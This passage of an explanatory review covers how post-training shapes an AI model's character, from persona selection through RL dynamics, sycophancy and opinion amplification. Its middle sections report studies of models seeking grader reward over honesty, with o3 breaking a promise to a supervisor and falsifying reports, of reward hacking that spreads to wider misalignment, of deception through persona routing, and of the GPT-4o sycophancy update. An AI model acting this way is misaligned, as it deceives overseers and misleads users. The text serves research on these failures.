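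*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes an intermediate position, in which post-training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers. The Assistant might combine a reference librarian's patience, a programmer's knowledge and a customer service agent's manners. It would also take on values from these fragments, so it could end up valuing things its developers never intended.

This position seems to fit the evidence best for models trained mainly on examples and preferences. It explains why parts of the character already exist in the base model even though the character as a whole is new. It also suggests why post-training may come closer to selecting an existing character in later assistants, since their pre-training data includes many conversations with earlier ones.

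### Is there anything behind the character?

People who accept that the Assistant is a character disagree about what produces it. The main question is whether anything other than a persona pursues goals, and Marks and colleagues describe a range of answers.

At one extreme is the view that the model is an agent wearing the Assistant as a mask. Supporters of this view often draw the model as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, holding up a friendly face. The agent plays the Assistant for its own reasons and might use the character to pursue them, as an actor might have Hamlet argue for higher pay for actors. Studying the Assistant would then not be enough to predict the model's behavior, because the agent could stop playing the Assistant in a situation unlike any in training.

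At the other extreme is the view that the model is a neutral simulator, which Marks and colleagues compare to an operating system. It computes what the Assistant would do and has no preference about the outcome. A looser version of this view allows simple additions to the simulator, such as a filter that blocks sexual content whichever character is speaking.

A router, a mechanism added in post-training that chooses among personas, falls between selecting a character and building one. Its choices can serve a goal. For example, a model trained to keep users talking might learn to pick whichever persona holds a particular user's attention, even if none of the personas has that aim.

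Marks and colleagues show how a router could deceive people without any character telling a lie. In their example, a base model has two personas: Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains the model to be well informed but to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when the Olympics come up. In the second case, Bob's denial is sincere but still misleads the user.

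It is also possible that another human-like persona is playing the Assistant, or that the model is writing a story in which a helpful assistant is later corrupted, without the Assistant itself planning this.

Post-trained models mostly behave like base models outside the chat format, which is some evidence against a strong version of the masked agent. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was given the text "Please write me a poem about cats" without chat formatting, it treated the text as part of a data file and completed the file. A hidden agent with its own goals would have little reason to do this.

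A coin-flip experiment is evidence against the view that a post-trained model is a purely neutral simulator. The researchers wrote a user message that promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on the flip. Heads meant a probability problem, which the model tends to like, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue the user's text. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions, with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped, the post-trained model gave a higher probability to the outcome it preferred, while its base model usually put the chances near 50%.

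A neutral simulator of users should have no such bias, because the result of a user's coin flip doesn't depend on what Claude enjoys. Those who favour the masked-agent view can say that the model itself has taken on the Assistant's preferences, while those who favour the simulator view can say that the Assistant's traits have spread to the model's other writing. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the preference that appeared in the user's turn was one the Assistant already had.

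### What reinforcement learning may add

Most of the evidence that post-training selects a character comes from training on fixed examples. RL is a harder test of this view, because the model produces its own answers and the reward alone determines which become more common. RL can build goal-directed behaviour without drawing on an existing persona. Networks that began with random weights learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without seeing any human games.

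It is less clear whether RL does something similar to language models. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pre-training, and another in which small models seemed to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch. They expect more post-training to weaken the case for selection, although they also argue that reusing a persona is the easy solution. In their experience, the selection view did not become a worse guide during 2025, even though post-training grew substantially that year.

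*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that RL works like updating on evidence. It studied a small decision problem in which a key usually works and the model must sometimes switch to a hammer. The base models hedged almost exactly as an ideal Bayesian would. RL closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the base model and the best possible policy, but the models' choices shifted towards whatever earned reward and no longer matched the ideal beliefs. When the hammer was very rare in the pre-training data, RL cut its already small probability by a quarter to a half, because a model can't be rewarded for something it never tries.

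RL also selects, but a behaviour's share grows with how much more reward it earns than the alternatives, whereas in the Bayesian picture a character's share grows with how well it explains the training examples. Suppose 1% of a model's programming answers cheat on the tests, and each round of training multiplies the odds of cheating by 1.5. After twelve rounds, 57% of the answers cheat, and we can calculate this without considering what sort of person would cheat.

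The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applied an equation of this kind, borrowed from population genetics, to 318 post-training runs. A model's behaviour after SFT predicted which alignment-relevant behaviours would appear later, but their frequency could change dramatically during RL. Predictions improved when they combined a behaviour's starting frequency with its advantage under the reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduced a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

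RL can also make a model's language unlike anything in its pretraining data. Reasoning models sometimes fill their private reasoning with strange or apparently meaningless wording. Koller (2026) proved in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that RL with verifiable rewards does not limit such drift, while SFT does. In his experiments, the drift arose on new kinds of reasoning task, where the desired behaviour couldn't be elicited from the base model. One would expect post-training to build behaviour rather than select it on such tasks, although odd wording in private reasoning is quite different from a change of character.

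### Pleasing the grader

A change in a model's goals would be more serious. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for such a change in OpenAI's o3. During RL, an automatic process called a grader scores the model's answers. A model whose goal is to help its users behaves the same as one whose goal is to get high scores from the grader, as long as the grader rewards helpfulness, so the researchers had to distinguish the two goals.

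Researchers gave copies of a model opposite false beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones, and another on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents described only what each party wanted, never what AI models do, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. If the copies each wrote code in the style they believed the grader preferred, they were following the grader's preference rather than the leadership's.

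The team tested four checkpoints from an o3 training run that aimed to improve ability and included no safety training. They made 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three coding-style questions and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more. Their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against leadership, changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints had merely become better at absorbing documents. The trend was clear on short Python problems but mixed on two other sets of tasks.

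In a separate honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish the job. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents said that the grader rewarded finished tasks and the leadership wanted honesty. It broke the promise 9% of the time if they said that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted finished tasks. An early checkpoint did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. RL had widened the gap from 16 percentage points to 78. A test about falsifying reports showed the same pattern.

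These results come from o3, now an old model, before any safety training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project published on 4 December, attempted a small replication on Olmo 3 before and after its RL stage and found no such effect. Olmo 3 may have had too little RL, or the wrong kind. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, suggests that more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely, because watching the grader earns reward in every environment, unlike a trick specific to one.

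A supporter of persona selection could accept everything Højmark and colleagues found. Pre-training data contains many people who work for the grade, such as students who ask only what will be on the exam, and RL may have selected a character like them. The late checkpoint's written reasoning sometimes reads like such a student's, noting that its answers usually get graded on whether the tests pass before concluding that it will break its promise. But a router that picks whatever response will score well would produce the same figures, as would an agent behind the mask that had learned to value reward.

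RL can also shift a character in the way the Bayesian picture predicts. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, found that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks during RL also misbehaved in unrelated tests. UK AISI's *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reproduced the experiment with openly available code. Reward explains why cheating spread through the programming answers, but not the misbehaviour elsewhere, which earned no reward. We would expect that wider misbehaviour from a model that had come to see the Assistant as a cheat.

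### What would tell the views apart

If post-training selects a character, changing the pre-training data while keeping post-training the same should change the finished assistant. Tice and colleagues (2026), whom Marks and colleagues cite, found that adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pre-training data made the post-trained assistant behave worse, and that adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. The same kind of experiment could settle whether selection explains reward-seeking. If removing text about exam-crammers and flatterers from the pre-training data made no difference to how a model behaves toward its grader after heavy RL, selection would be a poor explanation.

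Researchers could also trace reward-seeking back through training, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues did with evil. It would favour selection if a direction taken from the base model controlled grader-pleasing in the finished one, and building if the direction appeared only during RL. Højmark and colleagues report that in Claude Fable 5, internal signs of reasoning about graders grew over training, and that suppressing the model's representation of the grader lowered its reward. The growth doesn't show whether the representation began in pre-training. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* reports that a related habit, remarking that a situation looks like a test, was almost absent in pre-training, at about 1%, then rose with SFT, fell sharply at DPO and rose again with RL.

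Evidence for an agent behind the Assistant persona would be a preference that the Assistant lacks but that appears whichever character is speaking. The coin-flip test could be run on many characters and on text with no speaker. If the bias always matched the Assistant's preferences and weakened in text unlike a chat, leakage from the persona would be enough to explain it.

Researchers could use the Olympics example to test for routers. When the model denies knowing who won, they could check whether the answer is still active inside it, along with the features that accompany lying in other contexts. Both would be present if Alice were lying. If the model had switched to Bob, its activations should look like those of someone who doesn't know.

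## How demonstrations and preferences produce one recognisable voice

After post-training, an assistant has a voice that a computer program can recognise. For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues sent the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 and collected 11,000 replies from each. They trained a classifier on 10,000 replies per model and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

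The researchers then altered the text to find out which features identified the models. After they removed punctuation and formatting and shuffled the words, the classifier was still right 88.9% of the time, so word choice carries much of the signal. ChatGPT's replies often contained "certainly" and "overall", while Claude's tended to refer back to the prompt with phrases like "based on the text". When the researchers kept only the layout and replaced every word with a placeholder, accuracy was 73.1%. Accuracy stayed above 91% when another model paraphrased the replies or translated them into Chinese, and it was 58.1% for one-paragraph summaries, so the models' replies differ in content as well as wording.

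Some of this difference exists before post-training. A classifier told four base models apart 87.3% of the time, compared with 96.3% for their post-trained versions. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Formatting habits seem to come mostly from post-training, since layout alone identified the post-trained models 77.7% of the time and the base models only 38.5%. A classifier can use differences too small for a reader to notice, as long as they are regular, so high accuracy doesn't mean that a voice is striking.

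### Copying many writers

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, give the standard SFT objective as the negative log-likelihood of the example answers. For one answer, the loss is

loss = −log p(answer | prompt) = −( log p(token 1 | prompt) + log p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) + … )

Training lowers this number by raising the probability of each token in the example, given the tokens before it.

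Suppose many contractors write opinions on poems, and 50% write plainly, 30% warmly and 20% with jokes. A model that gives these styles probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has an average loss of 1.03 from the choice of style (with natural logarithms). A model that gives the plain style 0.9 and the other two 0.05 each has a loss of 1.55. The loss is lowest when the model reproduces the contractors' own mix.

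The model predicts each token from the earlier ones, so a reply that opens with a joke usually continues in the same spirit. The next reply may sound like a different writer, because copying many writers doesn't average their tones.

SFT produces a single voice when the examples already share one, as they do when one model wrote them all. Sun and colleagues trained two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on the same ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier could then tell the two apart with 59.8% accuracy, down from 96.5%. Guessing would give 50%. They also trained two copies of a third base model, Qwen2.5 7B, one on Llama's replies and the other on Gemma's. The classifier told those copies apart with 98.9% accuracy. In these experiments, the voice came much more from the example answers than from the base model.

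A small part of the data can create a habit. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced an open model's recurring fiction about "Elias" and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Developers also edit the data to change a model's habits. According to Lambert, much of character training consists of controlling the exact language in the data, for example by removing stock phrases such as "Certainly".

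### From a slight taste to a near-uniform voice

Preference training can narrow the mix even when the raters have only a mild preference. The usual reward model assumes the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

If raters choose the warm reply over the plain one in 55% of comparisons, the formula gives the warm reply a reward about 0.2 higher.

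The RL stage then maximises the average reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference model, which is usually the SFT version. The penalty is a number β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new model's answers. It is zero if nothing has changed. As Rafailov and colleagues explain, the best possible solution has a simple form:

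new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to one. A small β means a weak penalty. The table applies the formula to the contractors' mix, with a reward of 0.2 for warm replies and 0 for the others.

| | Plain | Warm | Joking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| β = 0.5 | 43.6% | 39.0% | 17.4% |
| β = 0.1 | 17.1% | 76.0% | 6.9% |
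| β = 0.05 | 2.9% | 95.9% | 1.2% |

At β = 0.1, for instance, exp(0.2/0.1) is about 7.39, so the warm style's weight becomes 0.3 × 7.39 = 2.22. The other styles keep their combined weight of 0.7, so the share of warm replies rises from 30% to 2.22/2.92, or 76%. If β were 1, it would rise only to 34%. Setting β to 0.05 has the same effect as applying the β = 1 adjustment twenty times in a row, and can turn a 55–45 preference among raters into a model that is warm 96% of the time.

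GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* how extreme this can become. With a β of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, and a reward gap of 0.1 between two answers that start out equally likely, the better answer becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. This narrow result is the correct solution to the problem the developer posed, so a better training algorithm would only reach it more reliably.

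Answers with equal rewards keep their old ratio, whatever the value of β. Plain and joking replies, for example, stay at five to two in every row of the table. So when an automatic checker gives every correct solution the same score, a rare way of writing a correct solution stays just as rare relative to a common one.

The formula describes the result of perfect training, which real runs don't reach. The effect of a given β also depends on how widely the rewards vary. And the model learns one voice across subjects only if the raters' taste is similar across subjects. If they preferred warm replies about poems and plain ones about tax, the model would learn a different voice for each.

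### How DPO reaches the same target

DPO gets to this distribution without a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the best solution to give the reward:

reward = β × log(new probability / old probability) + β × log Z

Z is very expensive to compute, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for any two answers to one prompt, so it cancels out of the difference between their rewards, and the Bradley–Terry formula needs only that difference. Substituting it gives a loss that depends on nothing but the two models' probabilities. With p for the model in training, p₀ for the reference model and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), the loss for one pair is

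loss = −log σ( β log( p(preferred) / p₀(preferred) ) − β log( p(rejected) / p₀(rejected) ) )

Before training, p equals p₀, both logarithms are zero, and the model implicitly predicts that raters will split evenly on every pair. If raters choose the warm reply over the plain one 55% of the time, the average loss falls until the model's implied prediction is also 55%. At β = 0.1, it reaches 55% when warm replies have risen from 30% to 76% and plain ones have fallen from 50% to 17.1%. The logarithms of those two changes differ by 2, and multiplying by 0.1 gives the reward edge of 0.2. With enough comparisons among all three styles, DPO should therefore arrive at the same row of the table as RL.

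The training steps are larger for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. Real training has limited data and stops early, so it takes experiments to find out how much the methods differ in practice.

### What raters and reward models favour

The most familiar bias is towards longer answers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analysed a set of human comparisons in which the preferred answers averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. Length, politeness and sentiment each had little influence on their own. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites findings by Eisenstein and colleagues that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight skew towards length in the preference data, as one would expect from the formula. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined the training data of widely used reward models to look for the origin of similar biases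 towards superficial features.

Correcting a reward model's bias towards long answers can reverse it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found a length bias in every reward model tested, but several newer ones were biased against long answers. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and the models could score a short wrong answer above a longer correct one.

Raters also seem to like familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, took 6,874 pairs of answers rated equally correct and checked whether raters found the more predictable answer more helpful. They modelled the reward as true quality plus α times the log of the answer's probability under a base model, so a positive α means that raters favour more typical text. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

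Putting this reward into the formula for the best solution raises each old probability to the power 1 + α/β. If this exponent is 2 and the three styles are otherwise equally good, the mix of 50%, 30% and 20% becomes 66%, 24% and 11%. With an exponent of 5, the plain style reaches 92%. Raters' preference for familiar text therefore makes the most common style even more common, even if no rater would name it as a favourite. The estimates of α may be too high, however. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing is probably also more predictable, so some of the apparent bias could be a reasonable preference for clarity.

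A preference for agreement affects the content of replies as well as their tone. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) used questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

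They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more replies made the final answer more sycophantic on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and more truthful on the rest.

The size of the change also depends on how often the model agreed before training. Under light training pressure, it is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the original probability of agreeing. For the same reward gap, a model that agrees with a user's false claim half the time shifts about 25 times as much as one that reliably rejects it and agrees only 1% of the time.

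SFT can produce this trait too. *Reward Bias Substitution* also cites an experiment in which SFT on warmer conversations, with no preference training, made five models about 40% more likely to affirm a user's false beliefs.

### The GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows how several of these pressures can combine. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company rewards a model using several weighted signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update included a signal from users' ratings, changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

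An invented example shows how sensitive such a balance can be. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.1 higher than a flattering one on the main signal, the flattering reply scores 0.3 higher on users' ratings, and the two replies start out equally likely. If the ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the candid reply still scores 0.02 higher overall, and at β = 0.05 the model flatters 40% of the time. If they make up 40%, the flattering reply scores 0.06 higher and the model flatters 77% of the time.

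A thumbs-up also comes from the person who wrote the message. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that users' ratings produce more sycophancy than those of independent raters, because people who hold a mistaken belief tend to prefer replies that agree with it. They haven't tested this, and OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes.

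OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The model did well on automatic tests, but none of those used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but a trial with a small number of users went well, so OpenAI released the update. The trial largely measured whether users liked the replies, which the new signal had also rewarded, so it was unlikely to reveal that they liked them for the wrong reason. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April, changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

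OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the subject, that a single default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users. A reward model has the same limitation, because it gives each answer a single score that reflects the raters' average taste.

### How much variety disappears

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracks this narrowing through 13 versions of Olmo 3 7B. Each version wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, including mathematics, fiction and contested moral questions. The researchers converted the answers to numerical representations of their meaning and measured the average distance between them.

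They compared three training routes. The Think models were trained on about 2.3 million worked solutions from just two teacher models, then went through DPO and RL. The Instruct models started from the Think model's SFT version and went through the same stages with data from more varied sources. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to RL. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

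| Route | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

These results fit the two mechanisms. Examples from two teachers leave little variety for DPO to remove, while broader examples preserve more until DPO reduces it. The comparison is slightly imperfect because Instruct began from a model that had already lost most of its diversity and regained some. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some other models are more varied than the text they should match, so a loss of variety isn't inevitable.

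In the stories, the number of effectively different answers among the 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6 for both Think and Instruct. A judge model still chose their stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. The Think model's stories became more alike in meaning but used a wider range of words and phrases than the base model's, so a recognisable voice need not have a small vocabulary.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When only correct answers were counted, 83% of the narrowing remained on an instruction-following test, but less than 10% remained on one programming test. Losing variety among correct answers matters to a poet who asks for five different endings, but not to a programmer who needs one working function.

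Karouzos and colleagues found that switching off the Think models' step-by-step reasoning didn't restore variety, and concluded that changes after training can't solve the problem alone. Prompting can recover more than that experiment suggests, because post-training narrows what models do by default more than what they can write. Zhang, Yu and colleagues recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity in creative writing by asking models for several responses with a probability for each, instead of a single response. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) similarly reports that models asked to choose evenly among several options gave the same one in more than 94% of calls, although they could describe the even distribution correctly.

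### One voice, different verdicts

Training can narrow a model's voice without making its character consistent, as the formula for the best solution shows. Suppose half the replies in each style mention that the poem repeats "sad" and half don't, and raters slightly prefer warm replies but don't care about the criticism. Warm replies with and without the criticism then earn the same reward, so training leaves their ratio unchanged. At β = 0.05, 96% of replies are warm, but only half mention the repetition. A poet who asks twice may get useful criticism once and only praise the next time, in the same friendly voice.

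Conversely, a model's voice can vary while its tendency towards candour stays steady. It may sound plain, warm or joking at different times but always point out the second "sad".

Karouzos and colleagues found something like the first case. On PRISM, a collection of prompts that includes contested questions of value, the Think model lost 78% of the base model's diversity of meaning. But its answers to the same prompt still showed more contradiction than agreement, as measured by a classifier that checks whether one text contradicts another. The answers had become alike in phrasing without settling on a position. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model was representing several reasonable views or was incoherent. The Instruct model's answers converged in position as well as phrasing.

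Whether a model disagrees can also depend on who is asking. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites a finding by Cheng and colleagues that models support either side of a moral conflict, depending on whose perspective they are given. Such a model could tell each person in a quarrel, in the same calm, sympathetic tone, that they are right.

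## How the character differs between post-training methods

Each stage of post-training usually has its own data, so researchers can't tell from a finished assistant's behaviour whether the method or the data made it blunt or partisan. To separate the two, they train copies of one model on the same data by different methods. Most of the experiments below use opinions on public questions, because opinions are easier to count than warmth or candour.

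### Eleven mixtures of opinion

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used OpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center asked American adults. They kept only the questions on which the most common answers of two groups fall on opposite sides of the scale. This left 200 questions that divide Democrats from Republicans, 156 that divide college graduates from people with at most a high-school education, and 104 that divide evangelical Protestants from everyone else. They trained on half of each set, in 25 rewordings per question, and held out the other half to test how far the opinions spread.

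For each pair of groups, the researchers built eleven training sets with the same questions, raising the share of answers from the first group (Democrats, say) from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. Each method uses that share differently. In SFT, it is the proportion of examples that give the Democratic answer. In DPO, every pair contains both groups' answers, and the share sets how often the Democratic one is preferred. In GRPO, the model samples eight answers to a question and is rewarded for those that match one group's answer. A random draw, weighted by the share, picks the group each time.

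The experiment used three base models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Before post-training, they chose the first option at least about 95% of the time, whatever the question, so every training path began with SFT to teach them the answer format. The five paths were SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by DPO and GRPO in either order. Every stage before the last used an even mix, so only the last stage pushed the model towards one group.

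Two scores describe the result. The agreement score compares how often the model gives each group's majority answer:

agreement = matches with group 1 / (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2)

An agreement score of 0.5 means the model sides with the two groups equally often. The amplification score is how far the agreement score overshoots the training mix, in the direction away from 0.5. Suppose 70% of the training answers are Democratic, and the trained model matches the Democratic majority on 88 of 100 questions, the Republican majority on 10 and neither on 2. Its agreement score is 88/98, or 0.90, and its amplification score is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20, or 20 points.

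Averaged over the eight uneven mixtures between 10% and 90%, amplification is at most 25 points, which a model would reach by siding with the larger group on every question. If the last stage had no effect and a model stayed at 0.5, it would score −25.

### Which paths exaggerate the majority

The table shows the published scores averaged over the three models and the three pairs of groups. The last column gives the model's confidence on the trained questions after an even mix. Confidence is 0 if the model gives every option the same probability and 1 if it gives one option all the probability.

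| Path | Amplification, trained questions | Amplification, new questions | Confidence after an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 | below 0.25 |
| SFT, DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 | about 0.7 |
| SFT, GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 | about 0.5 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 | above 0.9 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 | nearly 0.8 |

All five paths exaggerated the majority on the questions covered in training, and the two that ended in GRPO did so least. Only one of the 45 combinations of path, model and pair of groups went the other way. Qwen3 scored −5.7 on education after SFT, GRPO and DPO. On new questions, the models still moved towards the larger group, but usually by less than the mix. The averages combine very different scores from different models. After SFT and GRPO, Qwen3 scored between 1 and 4 points and OLMo 2 between 11 and 14.

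SFT's high score comes partly from recording only each model's most probable answer. SFT teaches a model to reproduce the mix of answers in its examples. A model trained on a 70–30 split would therefore count as siding with the majority every time, although sampling its answers would give the minority view 30% of the time. When Liu and colleagues recalculated the scores from the full probabilities, amplification shrank on every path, most of all for SFT. They warn that the ranking of the paths depends on which score is used.

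DPO pushes the probabilities of the two answers apart. For a model that began undecided, at this experiment's β of 0.1, the formula for the best solution turns a 70–30 split among the pairs into odds of (7/3)¹⁰, or nearly 4,800 to 1. Even when the overall mix is equal, the 25 rewordings of a single question can't divide equally between two answers, and a 15–10 split gives odds of about 58 to 1. That may be why models were so confident after DPO even when neither group had an overall majority.

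GRPO's low score is more surprising, because exaggeration increases the reward. If the Democratic answer is rewarded 70% of the time, a model gets the most reward by always giving it. But two things slow training toward that point. On a 60–40 mix, four prompts in ten push the model the other way. GRPO also learns only from differences in reward within a group of samples. If a model picks one option 99% of the time, 92% of its groups of eight contain only that option, and all eight answers get almost the same reward. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is why GRPO amplifies least after DPO, which has already made the model confident. If they are right, the low score is specific to these runs, and a longer run might exaggerate as much as DPO.

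A model with a low amplification score can still take firm positions. After SFT, DPO and GRPO, average confidence stayed above 0.85 whatever the mix. A model trained this way with an agreement score of 0.7 answers most questions firmly, taking the Democratic side on 70% of them and the Republican side on 30%.

The exaggeration largely disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. For this version, GPT-5.4 wrote a short argument for every answer, and SFT and DPO trained the models on both. Agreement then followed the training mix closely, and fell below it on the two paths ending in DPO. Many current assistants reason before they answer, so the table's figures may overstate the effect this training would have on them.

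### Undoing a preference

A developer may also start with a model that already leans one way. To study this case, Liu and colleagues used SFT to make eleven versions of Llama whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, then trained each further on all eleven mixtures.

A second round of SFT brought every version back to 0.5 with a mix of 40% to 60% opposing answers, so the earlier leaning hardly mattered. DPO on an even mix left the models close to where they had started, and the most extreme ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach 0.5. When training combined DPO and GRPO, some models could not reach 0.5 with any mix. With GRPO last, this happened to 4 of the 11 versions of Llama, 5 of Qwen3 and 8 of OLMo 2. With DPO last, it happened to 3 versions of Llama, 7 of Qwen3 and none of OLMo 2.

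SFT and DPO affect a model differently because they have different objectives. Suppose a model praises a weak poem 90% of the time and criticises it 10% of the time. If a developer trains it with SFT on examples that are half praise and half criticism, the loss is lowest at 50–50, wherever the model began. If the developer instead uses DPO on pairs in which praise wins half the time, the model goes on praising the poem 90% of the time. This is because the DPO loss depends on how much the relative probability of the two answers has changed since training began, and here it is lowest when that hasn't changed. To bring the model to 50–50 at β = 0.1, criticism would have to win about 56% of the pairs. If the model had started at 99–1, criticism would have to win about 61%.

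GRPO has a different difficulty with a 99–1 model, because most groups of eight would contain no criticism to reward.

The size of the gap between the methods may partly depend on their learning rates. SFT used 0.0002 and the other two methods used 0.000005, so each SFT step could move the weights about forty times as far. Lower rates are common for DPO and RL, so this is a fair comparison of typical recipes, but it can't show how SFT would do at the lower rate.

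Two models can also have the same agreement score but differ in how easily their answers change, and an audit of only the finished model's opinions would miss this difference. The researchers told models to ignore their instructions and pick the opposing group's answer. Among models on two-stage paths that ended up leaning Democratic, those that had leaned that way since the first stage switched on 14% of questions, while those that had begun neutral switched on 39%. On three-stage paths, further training on the opposing group's answers flipped 83% of answers in models that had gone from a Republican leaning to a Democratic one, compared with 28% in models that had leaned Democratic throughout.

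The leanings also passed to other models. Teachers with opposite leanings answered 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary test sets, covering commonsense reading, general knowledge and school mathematics. Smaller student models trained on those answers then took the opinion questions. Students of a Democratic-leaning teacher agreed with Democrats more than students of a Republican-leaning one did, and the same held for education and religion. Liu and colleagues found this gap for every teacher training path, every test set and all three student models, two of which came from different model families than the teacher. The gap was largest for teachers trained with SFT and GRPO and smallest for those trained with SFT and DPO, although the teachers had similar agreement scores, so training methods can evidently have effects that those scores don't measure.

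### Stances that SFT sets early

Multiple-choice answers leave out most of what a model would write. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) had models answer 550 open questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, at many points during training. GPT-4o judged whether each reply supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 judgements and agreed with 92% of them.

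The choice of SFT data made a large difference to how a 3-billion-parameter Llama replied about immigration. WildChat is a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, a model known for careful neutrality, and Alpaca is a set of model-generated tasks and answers. SFT on WildChat raised the share of neutral replies by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first 9% of training. SFT on Alpaca hardly changed that share but raised the share of supportive replies by 15 points. Each shift matched the slant of the training data. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. Developers use both datasets to teach general instruction-following, so the models learned these political stances from data that nobody had chosen for that purpose.

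Bhatia and colleagues then continued training on two popular preference datasets with three methods: DPO, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which is the RL algorithm of classic RLHF, and SimPO. SimPO is a relative of DPO that drops the reference model and only requires the preferred answer to beat the rejected one by a fixed margin. They describe the resulting changes as minimal. That description fits the change on abortion, where support rose by 5 to 11 points, better than the change on climate change, where it rose by 20 points under PPO and 27 under SimPO.

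They attribute the small effect to the data. The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets mostly take the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. Preference training teaches a model through the contrast between two answers, so it can't teach a stance that both answers share, though it can still teach a voice, which the previous section found it does well.

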